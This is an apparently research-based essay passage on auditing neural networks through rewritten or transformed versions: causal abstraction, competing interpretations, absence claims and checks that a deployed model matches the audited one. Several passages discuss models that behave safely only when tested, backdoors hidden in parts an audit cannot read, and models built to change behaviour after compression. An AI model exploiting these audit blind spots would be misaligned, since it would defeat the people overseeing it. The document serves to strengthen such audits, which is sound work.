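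A finding about a split neuron needs a different translation. Let the neurons in the three-neuron version of the worked example be p = ReLU(3x1 + 3x2), q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and r = ReLU(½x1 + ½x2 − ½), with the output ⅓p − q − 2r. The original's activations follow from these:

h1 = p/3

h2 = q/2 + r

With both inputs at 1, switching off q raises the output to 1, an effect that removing any one neuron from the original cannot produce. Under the map, switching off q corresponds to halving h2 in the original. Since q is 1 and r is ½, h2 falls from 1 to ½, and the output becomes 2 − 2 × ½ = 1. A claim that q and r do separate jobs has no counterpart in the original, because q is always twice r.

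DUNE works one step earlier, by splitting the sum that enters a neuron. Setting the subunit x1 of h1 to zero corresponds to deleting the weight from x1 to h1 while keeping the weight from x1 to h2. With both inputs at 1, either change gives an output of −1.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these translations is causal abstraction, which defines when one description of a system's causes and effects is a faithful version of another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use two maps. One, τ, translates the internal states of the original into states of the other description. The other, ω, translates interventions. The description is an exact transformation of the original if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

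τ(state of the original after i) = state of the description after ω(i)

Intervening first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating the intervention and then performing it. Geiger and colleagues prove that this always holds when the translation τ is one-to-one, as a rotation is. Every way of setting variables in the translated model then has a counterpart in the original. That counterpart may depend on what the original was about to compute, as in the formula for removing a concept, so it need not set a neuron to a fixed value.

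Many useful descriptions are not one-to-one, because they leave something out. Geiger and colleagues show that they can build any simplification of the usual kind from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y = ½ [ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1 + x2)]

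The simplification drops the third neuron, merges the other two, and keeps only which input is larger. The resulting rule is to check which input is larger and output it. This rule always gives the right answer, but it can't predict the effect of changing the third neuron. With inputs of 3 and 1, switching that neuron off lowers the network's output from 3 to 1, and the rule has no variable that corresponds to this change.

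For approximate rewrites, Geiger and colleagues compare the two sides of the equation over a chosen set of interventions and summarise the differences in one number. That number can be the average difference or, in a version by other researchers, the largest. An average can hide rare but serious disagreements, just as it can when comparing outputs.

Even a result that carries over exactly may not describe what the model normally does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss a network that copies its input x through three hidden units, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x, with the output 2 H2 + H3. Only H3 contributes in a normal run. Rotating the first two units by 45 degrees gives a = (H1 + H2)/√2 and b = (H2 − H1)/√2, and the output becomes

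√2 a + √2 b + H3 = x − x + x

In the rotated model, *a* seems to carry the input, because copying its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. In the original, the same intervention changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the whole effect on the output passes through H2, which is zero in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues call such results illusions. Wu and colleagues reply that the results reflect how networks spread information over several units, and show that the proposed test for illusions would also reject H3, the unit the network actually uses. An auditor can accept both points. The finding correctly predicts what the original does after the intervention, but to claim that the original *uses* a, the auditor also needs to check whether the units involved vary in normal runs.

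### Explanations that fit equally well

Approximate rewrites seldom come with a known map to the original model, so researchers have to search for one. They propose an algorithm, look for internal quantities that could correspond to its variables, and test the match, as He and colleagues did, with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another.

At least two descriptions fit the worked example on binary inputs. In the first, h1 detects that at least one input is 1, h2 detects that both are, and the output is 1 if only h1 is active. In the second, h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and the network subtracts twice the amount by which that count exceeds 1. Copying h1 from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) lowers the output from 0 to −1. The second description predicts this, but the first predicts no change, because at least one input is 1 in both runs. If the auditor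 records only whether the output is above ½, however, every swap fits both descriptions.

These two descriptions are compatible, since the first is a coarser version of the second. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible descriptions of a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive-or and listed its possible circuits. Eighty-five circuits computed the function perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto parts of it.

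Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. The circuit test was lenient because it deleted everything outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that criteria which account for the excluded parts could help. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from these small networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

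Interchange tests are meaningless if the map between the network and the algorithm is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that the hidden activations still distinguish all the inputs, which lets a complicated map do the computation the network should be doing. In language models with random weights, their maps passed every interchange test for the task of working out which of two people receives something, even though these models could not do the task.

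The theorem doesn't apply if the map has to be linear. It also doesn't undermine a known exact rewrite, because the map follows from the changes to the weights and doesn't need to be fitted. For an approximate rewrite, the auditor should decide what form the map may take before searching for it, and repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy passes too, the match isn't evidence about what the original learned.

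In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Sun and Toneva proposed comparing interpretations through the networks that implement them. They call two interpretations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. To estimate this for two models, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, then check how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. The score is 0 if a model is always closer, by this measure, to its own variants than to the other model, and approaches 1 if closeness doesn't distinguish the variants from the other model.

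One test of the method used hand-programmed transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of working out who receives something, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

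The definition only makes sense at a given level of detail, so an auditor who calls two mechanisms "the same" has to state the level. All networks with the same function share an interpretation that treats the whole model as a single step from input to output, while only identical networks share one that includes every weight. On binary inputs, the worked example and |x1 − x2| are equivalent at the single-step level but not at the level of neurons.

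### Equal functions with different representations

Some findings about a rewritten model don't hold for the original, even when the rewrite is exact. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, y = W2W1x. Any invertible change of the hidden coordinates leaves the function unchanged, as with the value and output weights of an attention head, but it can drastically rearrange the hidden activations. The researchers chose weights that arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They also took a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits and made its activations for 1,024 images resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing its classification of any training image.

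Judging two models by how similar their activations look can be misleading. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Sun and Toneva's test also compares activations, and although its variants provide a baseline, a low score could still reflect a difference in representation that has little to do with the algorithm.

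Equivalent networks can also differ in how they respond to noise. The simplest case is y = w2w1x, with two pairs of weights that both give y = x:

| Change, starting from x = 1 | Output with w1 = 1, w2 = 1 | Output with w1 = 10, w2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to x | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Add 0.1 to w1 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Add 0.1 to w2 | 1.1 | 2 |

Braun and colleagues prove the general version for their linear networks. The average damage from noise in the inputs depends only on the function the network computes, but the damage from noise in the weights grows with the size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights. In the digit classifier, rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with no effect made the network lose accuracy faster under weight noise. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rewritten model and the original tolerate small weight changes equally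 well.

At the last layer, equal functions do put a limit on how much representations can differ. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved in May 2026 that the final hidden vectors of two behaviourally equivalent models are related by an invertible affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. If h and h′ are these vectors and U and U′ the matrices that turn them into scores, the version without the shift is:

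if hU = h′U′ for every input, then h′ = hA for some invertible matrix A

The theorem assumes that h and h′ have the same number of coordinates, that both matrices have full rank, and that the final vectors span the whole space. Full rank means that the scores determine the final vector, so equal scores limit how h′ can differ from h.

The worked example and |x1 − x2| don't meet this condition, because a single output can't determine two hidden activations. No map of any kind can turn (h1, h2) into (d1, d2), because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same (h1, h2) but different (d1, d2). Language models are more likely to meet the condition, since they score tens of thousands of tokens from a vector with far fewer entries.

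When the theorem applies, an auditor can transfer a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) between the final layers of the two models and keep its scores the same by adjusting its weights to match the map. But the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where an auditor would usually look for intermediate steps. It also requires the two models to produce equal scores on every input, which distillation doesn't provide. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree, but the match gets looser as the output matrix gets closer to losing full rank.

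### Claims that something is absent

An auditor can show that a model contains something with a single example, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every place where it could be. He et al. compared the number of interventions each took in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Showing that some small set of attention heads could carry an answer took between 32 and 45,000 interventions. Showing that no single head could do so took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. Even a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs, and far more sets of three or more.

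If an auditor leaves out part of a network, a claim about the network can become impossible to settle. He and colleagues tried to measure how strongly the units of a four-unit network act as a whole. With one unit unrecorded, a valid 95 per cent interval had to cover, on average, at least 84 per cent of the possible range, however much data was collected.

An analysis of a rewritten model often leaves out the remainder. Suppose the original is the worked example plus the extra term from the section on pruning, 5 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3). A rewrite puts h1 and h2 into readable parts and leaves the extra term in the remainder. The output of the readable parts alone never exceeds 1, but when the inputs sum to 5, the complete model gives 5 − 8 + 10 = 7. The auditor can still claim that the model's output never exceeds 1 for sums up to 3, where the remainder is zero. If the remainder adds at most m on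 a wider range of inputs, the auditor can claim that the output never exceeds 1 + m there.

An exact rewrite contains every behaviour of the original, including any backdoor, and the same trigger sets it off in both models. However, an auditor may not be able to find the behaviour by reading the rewrite. It could lie in the unreadable remainder, in parts with inaccurate descriptions, or in a combination of parts that look harmless individually. Finding nothing in the readable parts therefore supports a claim about only those parts. It is even weaker evidence about the original if the rewrite is approximate, because the rewrite may have removed the behaviour.

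### Whether an audit needs the mechanism

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a way to audit models that may recognise when someone is testing them. It argues that safety claims concern what a model does, not what its internal representations encode, and that outside auditors can study behaviour without depending on the developer for access. On this view, a rewrite only has to produce outputs equivalent to the original's.

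*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite position. It proposes looking at internal states because a finite set of tests can't distinguish a model that is safe from one that behaves safely only during tests, but their internal states might differ. In an extreme example of this limit, He and colleagues built two small networks whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a given delay, so no number of trials that only set inputs and read outputs at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 on which network it was after about 17 trials.

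The first position is right for claims such as the one about postcodes, provided that the tests or proofs cover the relevant applications. A model's function also includes what it does when nobody is testing it, but an auditor observes only a small sample of that function, and the mechanism is evidence about the rest. For example, five of the language models that He and colleagues studied refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests. These rates did not show that the refusals depended on a single direction in the residual stream. After the researchers removed that direction, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests.

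Knowing a network's whole function does not settle whether it has hidden knowledge, because that is a claim about mechanism. The network that computes |x1 − x2| records which input is larger, but this cannot be read from its output. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough for an auditor who wants to remove an unwanted response. Predicting outputs is not enough for an audit of intentions or hidden knowledge. That auditor needs either an exact rewrite with a known map, or an approximate rewrite and interventions in the original model that confirm each internal step the conclusion depends on.

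## Keeping the audit tied to the deployed system

Users interact with the deployed system, which may run altered weights and which adds instructions, tools and filters. A finding about the original model therefore applies to what users encounter only if the deployed system runs the audited weights and nothing around them changes the behaviour in question.

Even a simple filter can make an audited claim false for the deployed system. Suppose a developer serves the worked example but replaces every negative output with zero. Users then get the outputs of the textbook network from the first section. The developer is still using the audited weights, but the deployed system's output does not fall without limit, as the audit claimed.

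### What can differ

| Difference | What it affects | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Stored weights and rounding | The output comparison, in the format in use |
| Pruning | Which weights remain | The output comparison and the interventions behind the conclusions |
| Adapters, merging or further training | The function itself | The rewrite and the audit, starting from the new weights |
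| Instructions and retrieved documents | The text the model receives | Behavioural tests with that text included |
| Tools | What the model can do, and what text comes back | Tests of the complete system |
| Filters | Which inputs reach the model and which outputs reach users | Tests with the filters on |
| Sampling settings | How the system picks from the model's probabilities | Tests with the same settings |

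*ALL-IN-ONE* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) confirms that people can build models whose behaviour changes after compression, so an auditor has to examine the compressed version itself.

Any of these differences can also appear after the audit, even if the model's name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the example of GPT-4o, which became unusually agreeable after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model kept its name the whole time. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

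Some of OpenAI's interfaces return a code that identifies the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each of the six model names they tested, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 per cent of any name's answers. Even names that include a fixed date, which developers treat as frozen versions, had many codes. A new code may reflect only different hardware or software, so an auditor can't tell from the name or the code whether the weights or the behaviour have changed.

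### Tracing a rewritten model to its source

A checksum can confirm that a deployed file is the one that was audited, as long as the file hasn't been modified. It is a short string computed from the file's contents, and in practice two different files never share one. Any rewrite changes the checksum, even though the function stays the same, as when h1 and h2 are swapped in the worked example.

The auditor can instead publish the checksum of the original file together with a record of the transformation. For the three-neuron version of the worked example, the record would be:

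1. Multiply h1's incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3.
2. Copy h2 and give each copy half of the outgoing weight.
3. Halve the second copy's incoming weights and bias, and double its outgoing weight.

Anyone with the original file can repeat these steps and compare the result. For a large model, the record also has to include the rotation matrix, the random seeds, the program and the numerical format. Rounding may still produce small differences on other hardware, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Methods that involve training, such as distillation, are harder to repeat exactly, so for those the auditor should also keep the finished model and its checksum.

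If there is no record, a statistical test can show whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that the two models started training from independent random weights. When nobody has reordered the neurons, checking whether similar neurons are in the same positions is enough. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the neurons of four fine-tuned models removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from a direct comparison of weights, but barely changed a score designed to ignore neuron order.

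Zhu and colleagues also developed a test that survives reordering. It uses the fact that each gated neuron computes two weighted sums, one for the gate and one that multiplies it:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record both sums for every neuron.
2. Pair the neurons of the two models so that their gate sums are as similar as possible.
3. Pair them again, using only the other sums.
4. Measure how well the two pairings agree, and combine the results across layers.

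Suppose a layer has neurons A, B and C, and someone reorders them as C, A, B. Matching neurons by their gate sums and matching them by their other sums both recover this order, because a neuron's two sums have to move together. With an unrelated model, the gate sums might give B, C, A and the other sums A, C, B. Two unrelated pairings of three neurons would agree one time in six, but chance agreement is extremely unlikely in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the test, because it leaves the neurons' sums unchanged.

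The researchers tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the result was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number double precision can normally store. For the 141 independent pairs, the results spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about one independent pair in 20 as related. The first and second Llama 7B models, which count as independent, scored 0.049, and two OLMo models that shared their training data but not their starting weights scored 0.027 at one point in training. Because the related pairs score so much lower, an auditor can use a far stricter threshold. However, the 69 related pairs come from the same few model families, so they are weaker evidence than 69 separate successes.

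The result stayed at the minimum after the researchers reordered, rotated and rescaled Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tuned versions. An earlier method's similarity scores for the two fine-tuned versions fell from about 0.99 or higher to below 0.16, close to the scores of unrelated models. The test also detected the relationship when the researchers retrained any one feedforward layer from scratch, and it matched all 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B to the layers of the larger model that Meta pruned to make it. The researchers did not test models with split neurons.

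The test has several limits:

- It needs the weights of both models.
- Its results behave like exact probabilities in these experiments, but no proof guarantees this.
- It can't tell whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.
- A distilled student with its own random starting weights counts as independent of its teacher.

The test's main limit for audits is that models with a shared origin may not compute the same function. Llemma counts as related to Llama 2 even after training on 750 billion more tokens. An auditor who relies on the test therefore still has to compare the models' outputs. Similar outputs don't prove a shared origin either. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's did, even though the first Llama was trained independently.

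### Confirming which model users reach

These methods connect the rewritten model to a file of weights, but a provider may be running something else. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

An auditor who has the weights can test from outside whether a service is running the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that sends 200 prompts and calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from that model. Honest providers use different sampling settings and instructions, which tend to make all the answers more surprising or all less so. The test corrects for this shared shift, counts the answers that remain very surprising, and compares the count with results from the real model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

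On 26 services believed to be honest, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The test never detected it when it wrote a tenth of the answers, and did so only 7 per cent of the time when it wrote a quarter. A minor update may be just as hard to detect. The test also accepts some changes in precision and default instructions as honest variation, though these changes may matter to the audit.

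*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends using similar statistical signatures to check that the deployed model matches the audited one. However, a provider who knows the test prompts could tune a new model to give the audited model's answers to them.

The stronger option is attestation, in which protected hardware signs each answer together with a description of the weights and software that produced it. Any change to the covered configuration shows up, even if the outputs look the same. The auditor could trace the signature to the original file's checksum, then use the recorded transformation to connect that file to the rewritten model. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation needs the provider's cooperation and a key-management infrastructure that AI systems don't yet have.

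### Why equivalence ends with further training

If a developer continues training the original model, training the rewritten model on the same data usually does not keep it up to date, even if the rewrite was exact.

Take a network with two weights, y = abx, and suppose that training tries to reduce (ab)²/2. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function. The table shows the product ab after one training step with a learning rate of 0.1:

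| Starting weights | ab before | ab after gradient descent | ab after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | −8.99 | 0 |

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is larger for the smaller weight. Adam rescales the gradients to similar sizes, so its first step lowers both weights by about 0.1. That barely affects a = 10 but reduces b = 0.1 to about zero. For the second network to stay equivalent to the first, the step would have to lower a by 1 and b by 0.01.

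Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that no standard optimizer keeps a transformer and its rescaled copy equivalent if both train at the same learning rate. The theorem covers gradient descent, AdamW (a common version of Adam) and Lion. It doesn't apply to reordering. Zhu and colleagues note that gradient descent and Adam treat a reordered network as the same network in a different order. Plain gradient descent also keeps rotated copies equivalent, but Adam generally doesn't, because it adjusts each coordinate separately.

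To measure the effect of rescaling, Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million parameters, then continued training from several equivalent copies, repeating the experiment with seven random seeds. Rescaling changed the loss by less than 0.000074 at the restart. After 5,000 more steps, the average perplexity was 24.62 for the rescaled copies and 20.84 for the unchanged ones. Balancing the paired weight matrices at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards lowered the rescaled copies' perplexity to 20.85.

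The rescaling in this experiment was deliberate and grew stronger in deeper layers, so ordinary rewrites may do less harm. But in GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, a rescaled copy predicted a different most likely token at 7.3 per cent of positions after only 200 updates. When Kim balanced both copies' weights and Adam's running averages before the restart, the two runs were identical.

The simplest solution for an auditor is to reapply the recorded transformation to the updated original. If training changes h2's outgoing weight from −2 to −1.8, repeating the rescaling that produced k2 gives −0.9, and the two forms are equivalent again. Reordering and rotation can be reapplied in the same way. After a split, the parts can still add up to the new weights, but their labels come from the old model and need to be tested again.

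### When an audit expires

An audit with no end date assumes that neither the model nor its use will change. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyses the effects of such changes in a different setting. Scientists often use a surrogate, a model that predicts the result of an expensive experiment, to pick the most promising of N candidates. The surrogate fails if the chosen candidate turns out much worse than predicted.

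To approve a surrogate, Ma and Zhao repeatedly let it choose from a new set of candidates and then measure the true value of its choice. About 300 such trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The approval holds for one fixed surrogate and one distribution of candidates. Retraining voids it. If the distribution changes, the guarantee weakens to

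failure rate ≤ ρ + Nβ

where ρ is the approved limit and β is the total variation between the old and new distributions. With ρ = 1 per cent and N = 100, a change of β = 0.001 raises the limit to 11 per cent, and a change of 0.01 makes it useless.

The formula gives a worst-case limit. In one experiment with 100 candidates per choice, it gave no useful limit at β = 0.03, but failures didn't exceed the approved rate until β reached about 0.2. The researchers renewed 48 approvals under the new distributions, and all of them held.

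The rule about retraining has stronger support. Two surrogates built with the same method overrated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of randomly chosen candidates. But when each was used to pick from 1,000 candidates, the pick was never overrated with one surrogate and always overrated with the other. Approval of a model therefore can't carry over to a retrained version just because the developer used the same method and the average scores look the same.

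Much of this applies to audits of rewritten models. If an audit samples single inputs, N is 1 and the limit becomes ρ + β. For example, ten thousand samples without a disagreement put the disagreement rate below about 0.03 per cent. If 1 per cent of use then moves to new kinds of input, the limit rises to about 1.03 per cent. The auditor would also have to estimate β, which is hard for text, so drawing a new sample is usually more practical.

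Ma and Zhao also prove that treating a surrogate's predictions as measurements can lead to false approval. An auditor would make the equivalent mistake by checking an updated rewritten model against the old rewritten model's outputs instead of the updated original model's outputs.

Other parts of the method apply less well to audits. The factor N comes from choosing the best of many candidates, which most audits don't do. The method compares predictions with true measurements, but there is no comparable measurement for a claim such as "the model uses this concept to decide". The formula also gives little protection against an attacker, who can push β close to 1 by sending only rare inputs. An exact rewrite stays equivalent to the original however the inputs change, but the descriptions of its parts may become inaccurate.

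### Deploying the rewritten model

A developer could avoid the question of transfer by deploying the rewritten model itself. Claims about its neurons and mechanisms would then be claims about the network in use. How much this costs depends on the rewrite:

| Rewrite | Cost of deploying it |
|---|---|
| Reordering, rescaling or one rotation for the whole residual stream | Same size and speed, apart from possible extra precision |
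| Splitting one layer with DUNE | About 17 per cent more time on the image model that Bağcı and colleagues tested, and more memory |
| Exact decision tree | Small for some networks, but over 7 million nodes for one with 96 hidden neurons |
| Transcoder in one layer of Pythia 160M | Prediction error like that of a model trained on a quarter of the data |
| Model trained with very few weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same capability |

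The rewrites in this table that add the least time and memory also do the least to make a model readable. A developer can save time and memory by adding the parts of a split layer back together, but this restores the original layer, and the auditor again has to show how findings about the parts apply to it. If a tree covers only the branches that inputs in a dataset follow, the developer has to keep the original network for other inputs or have the system decline to answer.

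Deploying the rewritten model makes most sense for small networks with a narrow task, such as scoring loans, where a readable tree may be accurate and fast enough. If the rewrite is approximate, the developer also has to accept its errors. The deployed rewrite no longer has to match the original in every respect, but it must perform well and behave safely. Its instructions, tools and filters still need testing, and further training would end its approval, as it would for the original.
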